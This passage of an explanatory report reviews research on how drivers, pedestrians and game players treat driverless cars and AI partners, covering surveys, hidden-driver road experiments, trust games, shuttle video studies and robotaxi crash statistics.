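*Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024) varied the incentives instead. Its online survey gave drivers scenarios based on the game of chicken and on the public goods game, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each person gains more by letting others make the effort. The scenarios also varied in time pressure and in whether the other car drove aggressively or conservatively. Drivers more often refused to cooperate when the other car drove conservatively, and this effect was stronger with driverless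 cars and in the games of chicken. Only moderate drivers cooperated less with driverless cars than with human-driven ones.

The two studies therefore disagree about which drivers take advantage of driverless cars. Ma and Zhang found that aggressive drivers do, while Zhang and colleagues found that moderate drivers do. The finding about the car's driving style is more useful than either result. It fits Millard-Ball's argument that people can take advantage of a driverless car because it is certain to yield, and it suggests that a timid driverless car would face more trouble than an assertive one.

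### Less risk, less guilt or less wrong

Liu proposes that people might bully a driverless car more readily because its caution makes bullying less dangerous, because they expect to feel less bad about it, and because they think bullying a machine is less immoral than bullying a person. The 2022 video experiment is the main evidence for all three reasons, since risk, emotion and moral judgment all shifted in the same direction. Because they shifted together, the experiment can't show which of them matters. The participants were also onlookers who rated anger and disgust, so the experiment did not measure a bully's guilt.

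A survey in the Chinese city of Changsha gives the risk explanation modest support. Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, asked 407 drivers whether they would go first at an intersection without traffic lights when a driverless car was approaching from the right. Chinese rules require drivers to give way to the car on the right, so the team counted going first as bullying. About 29% of participants believed that the driverless car would take evasive action if they pushed ahead. Participants were somewhat more inclined to go first if they were more confident that they and the car could handle the situation (standardized coefficient 0.162, where 0 means no link), and less inclined if they worried more about a collision (−0.120).

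Psychologists use the term moral disengagement for the ways people excuse conduct that breaks their own standards, for example by playing down the harm or denying that the victim is fully human. A driver might tell himself that a driverless car has extra safety features, or that rough treatment will push the manufacturer to improve it. Paschalidis and Chen developed a questionnaire to measure such excuses about driverless cars. They also cite a 1975 experiment in which Turner and colleagues blocked other drivers with a vehicle and linked hiding its driver behind a curtain to greater aggression. This suggests that not seeing a person may be enough to provoke hostility, even without automation.

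In Cooper and colleagues' online bridge game, most participants kept bullying the cautious car even though they knew it was unfair. They had nothing to fear from it, which favors the risk explanation, but the researchers did not compare the computer-controlled car with one that participants believed a person was steering.

None of the three explanations covers the anger in the survey of 622 people. A driver who cuts in because the car will brake is exploiting its caution, whereas a driver who honks at it for dawdling is retaliating. Designers could increase both behaviors by making the car still more cautious. Making it smoother and less hesitant should reduce the anger, and might also reduce the exploitation if other drivers became less certain that the car would yield.

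### Cars that ask for their turn

In the Changsha survey, Wang and colleagues also tested whether vehicle-to-vehicle communication, a radio link between cars, could discourage drivers from going first. In some scenarios, the driverless car used this link to send a request for the right of way, which appeared on the participant's screen. The request reduced the intention to go first, with a coefficient of −0.253, a larger effect than that of worry or confidence.

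The car already had the legal right to what it was requesting, so the message may have worked mainly as a reminder of the rule. The team did not test whether the same message from a human driver would work as well. The message also helps only if the other car can receive it, and a driver who has already decided to push in can ignore the screen. According to the abstract, the effect was stronger among older drivers, but the detailed results show the opposite, with a coefficient of −0.358 for people aged 18 to 30 and −0.250 for those over 40. Only about 20 participants were over 40.

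Wang and colleagues found that what they call subjective norms had the largest coefficient in the model, 0.660, and they conclude that social acceptance drives bullying more than emotion does. They measured these norms by asking whether the driver would push ahead if a passenger told him to, and whether he would do so over a passenger's objections. A driver who says yes to the second question has more or less declared an intention to push ahead, so the strong link comes partly from the wording of the questions.

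A more unusual remedy is to describe the car as having feelings. Yu, Qu and Ge (2026), in *Humanization or Intellectualization?*, had 347 Chinese drivers read about two robot drivers. ZX-21 was good at planning, memory and self-control, while Q could feel pride, fear, pain and hunger. Participants then imagined both robots driving badly in 18 situations, for example by constantly braking and accelerating in front of them. They were less angry with Q, made fewer excuses for mistreating it and were less inclined to drive dangerously around it (2.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.88 for ZX-21).

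Each participant rated both robots, so they could easily guess the purpose of the comparison. The study also didn't include a human driver, so it doesn't show whether people would treat Q as well as they treat a person. Yu and colleagues recommend that manufacturers develop such capacities, but no robotaxi feels hunger, and a company that implied otherwise would be deceiving the public to protect its cars.

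### Whether to leave driverless cars unmarked

If drivers are harder on cars they know to be driverless, a company could hide the fact. Paschalidis and Chen report that Volvo said in 2016 it planned to leave its first driverless cars unmarked so that other drivers would not be combative toward them. That year the head of Mercedes-Benz USA proposed programming the cars to be more aggressive instead. Liu, Zhai and Li concluded from their video experiment that driverless cars might need to blend in with regular cars in both appearance and behavior.

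Some other evidence supports this. Paschalidis and Chen describe a 2017 simulator study by TRL, a British transport research organization. Drivers accepted smaller gaps when more of the traffic was driverless, and they made more false starts when the driverless cars were easier to recognize. Similarly, in the crossing game, a pedestrian who can't tell the two kinds of car apart keeps waiting as long as most cars have human drivers.

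Driverless cars would be hard to keep disguised because of their sensors and empty driver's seats. Even one that looked ordinary would be recognizable when it waited three seconds at a green light. Since people take more advantage of cautious cars, hiding the sensors would achieve little unless the car also drove less cautiously, which could reduce the safety that justifies driverless cars.

Other people on the road also have good reasons to want to know whether a car is driverless. Some of Ma and Zhang's defensive drivers said they were more careful around the driverless car because they couldn't communicate with it. One said that at a stop sign they could signal to a person to go first, but not to a machine. If the car were unmarked, such a driver might wave it on and mistake any movement for a reply. Police officers and paramedics need to know at a glance whether there is a driver to talk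 to. The Changsha result also counts against disguising driverless cars, because the car there got better treatment when it was identified as driverless and signalled a request for its turn.

The case for unmarked cars rests largely on one video, a simulator study and a carmaker's guess about how people around its future customers would behave. The anger survey suggests that hiding that a car is driverless could spare it some hostility when it drives badly, but improving its driving is a more lasting way to reduce hostility.

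### What a stated intention leaves out

Most people are reluctant to admit that they would bully another driver. If they think bullying a machine is less wrong, as the 2022 video suggests, they will also find it easier to admit. Surveys that compare the two kinds of car could therefore be measuring candor as well as behavior, and a larger sample would not fix this. Part of the difference that Liu and colleagues found in 2020 could have this cause. A driver who would cut off both cars equally often might give a 2 for the human-driven car and a 4 for the driverless one.

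Survey scores also don't measure how often drivers would cut in. A driver who rates his likelihood of cutting in at 4 out of 10 doesn't mean that he will do it in 40% of encounters, and he probably couldn't say how often he does it now. This limits how the results can be used. Liu (2024), in *Machines meet humans on the social road*, argues that many simulations predicting large safety gains from driverless cars overlook or oversimplify how people interact with them. To correct such a simulation, a modeler would need to know how many drivers cut in per thousand encounters and how closely, which a questionnaire can't measure.

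As Li and colleagues point out, the answers also depend on how honest people are and how well they can imagine the situation. Many of the Europeans who answered in 2016 had never seen a driverless car, even a test vehicle. In Changsha, Wang and colleagues used a convenience sample, and 79% of it was between 18 and 30. A person who has shared streets with robotaxis for years may have stopped noticing them or learned how much room they leave.

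All these participants answered as drivers, and the scenarios gave them a practical reason to be aggressive, such as a slow car ahead or a turn to make. The studies provide little evidence about pedestrians, and none about people who put a cone on a hood or stand in front of a car to amuse a friend. Even for drivers, measuring the gap they actually accept requires a road experiment with a car that looks driverless.

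## What people do when a test car looks driverless

Researchers began running such experiments before they could use real driverless cars. In the winter of 2015, California still required a person in the driver's seat of every self-driving test car, so a team at Stanford University disguised the driver as a car seat to see how pedestrians would react to a car that looked empty.

### How to hide a driver

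In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person operates a machine that participants believe is working by itself. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, describe two ways of doing this with a car. The driver can wear a costume that looks like an empty car seat, so that people see what looks like an empty robotaxi. Or he can steer from a second wheel on the other side while a decoy sits in the usual driver's seat, so that people see someone behind the wheel who isn't driving.

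The Stanford team hid the driver of a Volkswagen e-Golf inside a fake seat made of wire mesh and papier-mâché. They pulled an ordinary seat cover over it, with see-through black fabric around the driver's head. He wore black gloves and held only the bottom of the steering wheel. The team also fitted the car with imitation sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car."

The method lets researchers choose when the car arrives and how it brakes. The people it records don't know they are in an experiment, so they have no reason to make themselves look considerate, as they might in a survey. But the hidden driver knows what the study is about and will always brake to avoid hitting someone. In 2015 he also had little to imitate, because the team knew of no standard for how self-driving cars behave and had only anecdotes, such as that they drove slowly.

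### Pedestrians and cyclists at Stanford

For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) drove the disguised car on the Stanford campus around midday on three days. At one site, it crossed a busy sidewalk, where pedestrians had the right of way, as it left a parking lot. At the other, it went around a traffic circle full of cyclists. A coordinator radioed the hidden driver so that he reached the sidewalk just as someone was about to cross. Cameras recorded 49 people at the parking lot and 18 at the circle. Interviewers then spoke to 30 people, of whom 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

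The hidden driver drove cautiously on the first day. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later and sometimes started moving again just as a pedestrian was about to cross. Some people hesitated or slowed down, but most still walked in front of the car. Only two of the 67 people clearly went around it to stay out of its way, both on the second day.

One interviewee at Stanford would have had "a really negative reaction" to a person who drove like that, but was less bothered by an autonomous car because the idea was interesting. Liu's survey respondents, by contrast, reported more anger at a driverless car than at a human driver for the same annoying behavior. Novelty may explain the difference, since the people at Stanford had just encountered something rare and exciting, while the survey respondents were imagining a nuisance.

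The experiment is good evidence that an empty driver's seat doesn't frighten most people away. It is much weaker evidence about whether people exploit driverless cars, because people at the parking lot had the right of way. The team also didn't film the same car with a visible driver, so it isn't clear whether people crossed sooner or closer than usual. Rare behavior could also easily be absent from 67 encounters. If one passer-by in 50 would harass a driverless car, a sample that size would still include no harassment about a quarter of the time.

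Rothenbücher and colleagues also point out that drivers are more likely to stop for a pedestrian who stares at them, but a stare has no effect on software that follows fixed rules. In a British hidden-driver study, *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), the car had human-like displays, and some pedestrians still gestured to show that they wanted to cross or to thank the car, although they could see no driver. The group continued this work in another road study, *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025).

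### Ten cases of griefing

Sirkin, a member of the Stanford team, later worked on hidden-driver studies that did record people interfering with the car. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) describes ten cases of griefing observed over four years, in five studies in three countries. The cars again had a driver dressed as a seat, along with imitation sensors and the words "Driverless Vehicle". The cases ranged from playful to aggressive. According to Paschalidis and Chen, they included verbal abuse and tests of the car by pedestrians and one driver.

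Moore and colleagues chose the word "griefing" over "bullying" because some of these people didn't intend anything violent or demeaning. They use it for everything from curiosity to vandalism, because any behavior that delays the car can be a problem for its operator and passengers. They think curiosity was an important motive. It can explain why someone steps out to see whether the car will stop, but it doesn't explain shouting at the car as well. They also suggest that people may assert themselves because they are unsure of their own status next to a driverless car.

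Calculating a rate from the ten cases requires knowing how many people met the car. If each of the five studies had filmed 67 people, as *Ghost Driver* did, the rate would be about 3%, and it would be lower if they had filmed more. Most people had probably never seen a driverless car before, so the rate might also change as they got used to it. Moore and colleagues expect griefing to subside but don't know how long this will take.

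Their main paper, also titled *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, adds design principles for dealing with griefing. The team calls these principles speculative and offers them to stimulate discussion. The general advice is to design cars expecting that some people will grief them.

### Drivers and a self-driving Prius

The closest thing to a measurement of exploitation on a real road is a Dutch study, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022). In it, 18 men drove their own cars on a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg, where they repeatedly met a Toyota Prius. On some runs the Prius looked like an ordinary car. On others it had an imitation laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands less visible. The same professional drove it at the same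 speeds each time. He didn't wear a costume, so participants could still see a person in the driver's seat.

On each run, the participant first waited in a parking lot while the Prius approached at 40 kilometers an hour (25 mph). He lowered his hand when he thought it was no longer safe to pull out in front of the car. This measured his critical gap, the smallest space in traffic he would accept. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometer at up to 60 kilometers an hour, until it slowed to 40 to prompt him to overtake.

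The men accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the Prius when it looked self-driving. Partway through, some of them read that the self-driving car drove very safely and predicted other people's behavior accurately. Their average critical gap then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, which at the car's speed means pulling out about 14 meters closer to it. The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average fell only from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds.

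These figures come from groups of nine and eight men, and the groups already differed by two seconds before the men read anything. The reassured men were also on their later runs, so practice may have made them bolder, though it had little effect on the men who read the warning.

Soni and colleagues also concluded that participants cut back in more closely after overtaking the self-driving version than after overtaking the ordinary one. However, the headways they report in seconds are all for the self-driving version. Participants left a gap of 1.3 seconds when they had read the reassuring note and 1.7 seconds when they had read no note.

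The self-driving label did not significantly change how closely participants followed the Prius, how much room they left beside it or how fast they passed it. Soni and colleagues point out that a driver who is following or passing controls the distance, whereas one who pulls in ahead relies on the car behind to keep it safe. This fits Song's traffic model, in which drivers cut in front of an automated car because they count on it to brake. It also suggests that participants were exploiting the caution they expected from the car, rather than driving worse around it in general.

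The main weakness is that participants lowered a hand instead of actually pulling out, so waiting too long could not cause a crash. The men also knew there were two versions of the car, because the team had shown them pictures of both, and most had a master's degree or a doctorate. They said they felt safe because a driver could always take over, which may be why the warning had so little effect. Reddy's doctoral dissertation, *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (2025), examines what such behavior means for traffic efficiency.

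### Mixed results from simulators and test tracks

Time pressure can also make drivers bolder. Trende and colleagues (2019) tested 17 people in a driving simulator in Germany after telling them that automated cars drive defensively, according to Ma and Zhang. Participants in a hurry were more likely to accept a gap in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one. Soni and colleagues describe the setting as an intersection, while Paschalidis and Chen describe it as a motorway merge. Some participants in TRL's 2017 simulator study said they felt more confident around an automated car because they assumed that it would react faster and that its makers had programmed it to avoid crashes.

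Other studies found little or no change. According to Soni and colleagues, Fuest and colleagues (2020) made automated cars easy to recognize in a simulated drive and found no difference in how participants drove or felt. Liu reported that Wong (2019) found only one difference. Mirnig and colleagues (2020) saw no risky driving when six drivers interacted with a shuttle on a test track, but Paschalidis and Chen note that the low speeds and controlled conditions may have affected this result.

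Average driving behavior can also stay the same when individual drivers change in opposite directions. Soni and colleagues summarize a Chinese field test with ten drivers, in which those who believed in automated vehicles followed them closely, skeptics kept farther back and neutral drivers didn't change. In their own test, half the men followed the self-driving Prius more closely than the ordinary one and the other half less closely. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants behaved significantly differently among automated vehicles, but they changed in different ways, so the overall size of the effect was unclear.

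### Money games against a machine

Other researchers have studied how people treat AI without any driving involved. For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine online experiments in which nearly 2,000 people played simple games for small sums. Each participant knew whether their partner was another person or an AI program. The program imitated how people had played, so it cooperated about as often as people did.

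In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 100.

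Chicken has the same reward for cooperating, but a player who gives way alone still gets 20 points, and both players get nothing if neither gives way.

Stag Hunt is different because a player scores lower by abandoning a cooperative partner, earning 50 points instead of the 100 each player gets when both cooperate.

Karpus and colleagues also designed a game called Reciprocity. In its last step, a player whose partner has just taken a risk for her can share the winnings equally or keep everything.

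| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, opener | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, responder | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last step | 43% | 22% |

The differences for the opener and for Stag Hunt are small enough to be due to chance. In the other rows, people cooperated significantly less with the machine, taking advantage of it when they stood to gain. Mistrust doesn't explain this. In the Trust game, 83% of responders expected the machine to cooperate and 79% expected a person to, and a responder who got to choose already knew that the opener had cooperated. A wish to beat machines doesn't explain it either, because in Stag Hunt people could have finished ahead of the machine by giving up some of their own winnings, and few did.

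They also felt less bad about it. In Reciprocity, players who kept everything reported significantly less guilt if their partner was a machine. In the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, Americans who exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average for a person and 0.7 for a machine, on a scale from 0 to 6. Guilt was fairly mild even toward people, but these averages leave out everyone who cooperated, and some of them may have done so to avoid feeling guilty.

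The result for Chicken, the game most like a contest over right of way, is less secure than the Trust result. When Karpus and colleagues repeated both games with different descriptions of the machine, people still exploited it in Trust but cooperated more than before in Chicken. The researchers attribute the increase partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps because of the pandemic.

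In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated with people 52% of the time and with AI 49% of the time, not a significant difference. But those who refused to cooperate were more often trying to exploit their partner when it was an AI. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation, but cites evidence that people are more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it.

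### Japan and the United States

Karpus's group then ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American players (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese responders cooperated with a machine and 66% with a person, whereas the American figures were 34% and 75%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players cooperated with machines 42% of the time and with people 41% of the time.

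Japanese players rated their guilt at 2.5 after exploiting a machine, about the same as after exploiting a person. Americans who exploited a machine rated theirs at 0.7. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to see robots as having feelings, but they call this speculation. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, Chinese drivers were gentler with a robot driver that could supposedly feel pain, which fits this explanation.

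Karpus and colleagues go further than their data allow when they describe exploitation of machines as absent in Japan. Across both games, 61% of the Japanese players they analyzed cooperated with a machine and 69% with a person. By their own calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The evidence that the countries differ is stronger, but it comes only from the Trust game, because the difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not significant.

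### How far a money game resembles a road

Karpus and colleagues connect the games to traffic with an example of two drivers who meet where a broken-down truck narrows the road. If both slow down, they can pass each other. A driver who expects the other to slow down may be tempted to push through, but if both try this, both have to stop. Karpus and colleagues model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which makes sense only if a driver would rather be stuck in a standoff than brake while the other pushes past. Most drivers would probably rather brake and get moving again, which would make the game closer to chicken.

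The stakes are also much lower in the online version of Chicken than on the road. A player who pushes ahead gains 30 points if the other gives way and loses 20 if not, so pushing ahead gains points on average if the chance that the other player won't give way is below 60%. In the crossing example based on Millard-Ball's argument, the equivalent threshold was about 0.1%, because a pedestrian who misjudges could be hit by a car. People who will bet 40 cents that a machine will give way may therefore be unwilling to risk their lives on it.

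But the games could also understate how much people exploit driverless cars. The machine in Chicken gave way only about as often as people did, whereas a robotaxi almost always brakes for someone in its path. A driver who knows this has much less to fear than an online player did. The difference could matter most in slow traffic, where a misjudgment is more likely to cause a dent than an injury.

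The machine's points also didn't benefit any particular person. In some of the repeat experiments, they earned money for an institution, and responders in the Trust game still exploited the machine. A robotaxi, however, may carry a passenger who would be delayed. The 2025 paper cites research showing that people share more with a computer when its winnings go to a human, so the games may be a better guide to how people treat an empty robotaxi than an occupied one.

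Ophelia Deroy, the senior author, warned in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) that driverless cars will cause jams if nobody lets them join traffic. The 2025 paper predicts that driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York if the games reflect real behavior, but leaves open whether they do.

### Where the results agree, and their limits

The driving and game experiments both suggest that people take more advantage of a machine when they have something to gain, expect it to accommodate them and face little risk themselves. The Dutch drivers accepted smaller gaps with the labelled Prius when it would have had to make room, but the label made no consistent difference when they had to keep the distance themselves. Online players exploited the machine when they gained by it and mostly cooperated when they didn't. Neither group needed to dislike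 machines to behave this way. Outright hostility was rare in the road studies, but the ten cases of griefing show that it happens even when there is no real robotaxi company to resent.

Novelty could distort these results in either direction. At Stanford, some people photographed the car and posted about it online, and their excitement may have made them unusually tolerant. Curiosity may have led some of Moore's pedestrians to test a car they would have ignored a year later. But people may exploit the cars more as they gain experience with them. Participants in Cooper's bridge game needed a few rounds to learn that the cautious car would back off. In the Dutch test, men who followed the self-driving Prius before overtaking it left less room in front of it with each encounter.

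The places and people studied were also unusual. Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledge that a Silicon Valley campus may attract people especially interested in automation. The Dutch road carried about 30 vehicles an hour, so participants had no line of impatient drivers behind them. Karpus and colleagues recruited their American players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Cooper and colleagues also used. None of these experiments followed the same people over months of sharing streets with driverless cars, so they can't show whether people become bolder or lose interest.

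## Everyday traffic around working robotaxis and shuttles

Video of ordinary traffic captures unstaged encounters with vehicles that really are driving themselves. An early collection comes from CityMobil2, a European project that ran small automated shuttles on public streets.

### Shuttles in France and Greece

*Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than 22 hours of video from cameras on automated shuttles. The shuttles ran in La Rochelle, France, in the winter of 2014–15 and in Trikala, Greece, a year later. They had no steering wheel and traveled at only 7 to 14 kilometers an hour (4 to 9 mph). Observers noted each time someone entered a shuttle's path within about five meters, or changed course or stopped because of it. They sorted 516 of these interactions into five types.

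| What people did | La Rochelle | Trikala |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 140 | 85 |
| Crossed in front of it | 61 | 125 |
| Changed course | 27 | 36 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 15 | 22 |
| "Tested" it | 2 | 3 |

The tests, which this report would call griefing, made up 1% of the interactions. A teenage girl stuck out her leg as the shuttle approached, two men jumped in front of it on separate occasions, and two boys ran back and forth ahead of it. In the fifth case, a man seemed to be talking to the operator on board, so it may not have been a test.

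The observers also counted 14 near misses, or one for every 100 minutes of video. (Madigan and colleagues give the rate as one every three hours, which doesn't match their totals.) Only one near miss, in which a man jumped out at dusk, looks like deliberate provocation. Most of the others happened at corners, at crossings or among people strolling near cafés, some with their backs to the shuttle. Confusion about priority probably contributed. In Trikala, the shuttle had priority at intersections and didn't have to obey the traffic lights, and at one pedestrian crossing it apparently didn't stop completely.

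Some people gave way to shuttles when they didn't have to. In Trikala, nine interactions at zebra crossings involved someone stopping for the shuttle, three times as many as chance would predict, although pedestrians should have had priority there. Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023), in *Stopping Aside*, studied video of pedestrians stepping aside, stopping and letting another shuttle pass.

In both towns, people traveled close beside the shuttle more often on narrow stretches, and cyclists did this more than other road users. The cyclists may have been confident that the shuttle wouldn't swerve, but they also had reason to overtake a vehicle moving at 10 kilometers an hour. Madigan and colleagues had no video of a human-driven shuttle on the same routes, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

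*Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol, 2022) offers a rough comparison with a human-driven vehicle. It analyses 5.6 hours of video from a small electric vehicle that a person drove slowly through shared areas on and near a university campus in Sydney. Pedestrians changed course in 36% of the 304 interactions and stopped to give way in 7%, the same share as in the two CityMobil2 towns. The coding rules differed, but people evidently make way for a slow vehicle whether or not it has a driver.

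### Drivers behind a slow shuttle

Drivers in Norway were less accommodating. *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) summarizes several hundred hours of video from four pilot projects, usually with an operator on board. At one site in Oslo, 14% of drivers who had a chance to overtake the shuttle illegally crossed a double yellow line to do so. At T-intersections in a residential area of Ski, a town south of Oslo, half of the drivers did not give way to the shuttle when it had priority.

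These are among the few measured rates of driver behavior around a working automated vehicle, and they are high, but they don't show how many of the same drivers would have overtaken a slow tractor or ignored another car's priority on a quiet street. *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles* (2021) identified 83 encounters in 220 hours of video from one Oslo intersection and concluded that some road users took advantage of the shuttles' defensive style. In Rochester, Minnesota, anecdotes about aggressive following and overtaking near a slow shuttle led the Minnesota Department of Transportation to sponsor a study of drivers there.

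The shuttles gave other drivers many reasons to be impatient. Pokorny and colleagues saw them stop hard when someone came near their programmed path, and once for a bird. After a hard stop, the shuttles often had trouble restarting, and the operator had to take over. In Ski, operators began taking over as soon as they saw a pedestrian ahead, to avoid another needless stop.

### Stopping when it should go

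Waymo's cars are much more capable than those shuttles, but they have also had trouble taking their turn. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen called this the halting problem in a 2023 paper, borrowing a term from computer science. They studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly made by enthusiasts trying out self-driving cars.

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a video of a family of four waiting at the curb of a residential street with no crosswalk. As a self-driving car slowed, the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back onto the sidewalk. Someone in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

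Millard-Ball's model assumes a pedestrian who wants to go first and can do so because the car is cautious. This family wanted the car to go first, and its caution put them in danger. The encounter also complicates the idea that people learn to rely on the car, because from the curb they can't easily tell whether a stopped car is waiting for them or about to move again.

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States. Drivers at a four-way stop work out who arrived first from small movements. Brown describes self-driving cars that stopped, waited a long time, then moved off at the same moment as someone else and had to stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who films shuttle buses, argues in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that stopping is not always the safe option, because it creates uncertainty for everyone else. She says that if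 people are making room, the vehicle should accelerate quickly into the space. The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* also warns that stopping in the road at any perceived problem can cause bigger ones.

*Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same problem with other robots, and that bystanders repeatedly have to do the work of coordinating with them. People clear a space, wait, or walk around. Most do this without complaint, but they didn't ask to, and a resident who does it every day could come to resent the machine without ever wanting to attack it.

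YouTube videos can't show how often any of this happens, because people tend to upload rides in which something goes wrong. Software that hesitated in a 2023 video may also behave differently now.

### What caution costs the passengers

Passengers can see how other drivers treat a robotaxi. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (2026), Deng and He interviewed 18 people in China, most of whom had used Apollo Go, in October and November 2025. They also took 22 rides themselves.

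A man who had ridden in a Pony.ai robotaxi in Guangzhou said that it "doesn't dare to compete for lanes" and that other drivers dare to cut in front of it. He said it then drives very slowly and that he would not choose it if he were in a hurry. A woman in Wuhan said her robotaxi braked hard every time another car changed lanes or overtook, because drivers there don't necessarily yield.

The first passenger describes drivers exploiting the robotaxi's caution, as Song's model predicts. But he had taken only two or three rides and was guessing at the other drivers' motives. The woman's account suggests instead that Wuhan drivers cut in on everybody and the robotaxi just reacts more sharply. A human taxi driver in the same spot might close the gap, honk or swear. Deng and He did not record how often drivers cut in on robotaxis and on ordinary taxis, so the interviews don't show which explanation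 is right.

Passengers lose time and comfort whatever the drivers' motives. One woman remembered her car letting others go first and stopping for more than 30 minutes. Another passenger's car met a second robotaxi at a turn, and they sat facing each other for 10 or 20 minutes, each apparently waiting for the other to move. A man in Chongqing complained that a robotaxi might drive another kilometer to make a legal U-turn where an ordinary taxi would just turn around. He wanted the car to bend the rules slightly when it was safe.

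Several passengers also valued the cars' restraint. The man who complained about being cut off in Guangzhou said that human drivers get into arguments when someone cuts in, whereas a robotaxi stays calm. Low fares can also make up for a slow ride. One woman put the fare at seven or eight yuan (about a dollar) for a trip that would cost about 30 yuan by taxi. But Deng and He found that fares later rose, in some cases to nearly twice the price of conventional ride-hailing. All 18 people they interviewed were under 30, and older or busier passengers may be less forgiving.

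### Why other drivers hit them from behind

If drivers lose patience with robotaxis, or if the cars brake unexpectedly, some of the effects should appear in crash reports. Older reports seemed to show this, since driverless cars were rear-ended in over 60% of their crashes, compared with about 14% for ordinary cars.

Impatience could explain the difference, since an annoyed driver follows too closely. So could unexpected braking, when a car stops for something the driver behind can't see or wouldn't stop for. Location could also explain it, because driverless cars have mostly worked in cities, where traffic stops constantly, while ordinary cars also travel on highways and rural roads. Crash reports usually record who hit whom but not what the driver behind was thinking, so they may not distinguish an angry driver from one looking at his phone.

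The two percentages may not measure the same thing. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, shows how difficult the comparison is. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact with a driverless car, but people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the 736 crashes companies reported from 2021 to 2024 were too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police.

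These small bumps, which two human drivers might settle informally, don't seem to explain the 60% figure. In the newer reports, rear-end crashes made up 36% of all 736 cases and 33% of the 159 that were possibly serious enough to involve the police.

Comparisons of rear-end crashes between Waymo cars and human drivers depend on the definition used. Among human drivers in the same cities, 31% of crash involvements were front-to-rear, counting both the striking and the struck vehicle, but only 11% were cases of being struck from behind in a two-vehicle crash. For Waymo cars without a driver, the figures were 30% and 20%. Comparing the broad figure for one group with the narrow figure for the other would show a large difference that was mostly an artifact of the mismatched definitions.

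Over the 50 million miles in the study, Waymo's cars were struck from behind 13 times in two-vehicle crashes, while human drivers would have been struck about 22 times. Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle twice, compared with about 22 times for human drivers. Being struck still makes up a larger share of Waymo's crashes, 20% against 11% in the fair comparison, mainly because its cars cause so few of the other kinds.

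Other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind at a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, although with 13 crashes the margin of error just includes no difference. This is evidence against a wave of rear-end crashes caused by impatience or sudden braking, but it does not show that drivers treat the cars well. The robotaxis' caution may invite drivers to cut in, and when it also lets the car brake in time, the cut-in does not appear in the crash data.

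### The safety record

Across all crash types, Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower. The comparison covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin and left out freeways. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

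Crashes that injured someone were 81% less common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Part of this advantage comes from empty cars, since 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles that crashed had nobody inside to hurt. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving. There were also too few crashes to conclude much about people outside the car. Waymo's cars had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and the cyclist crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below the human rate to more than three times as high.

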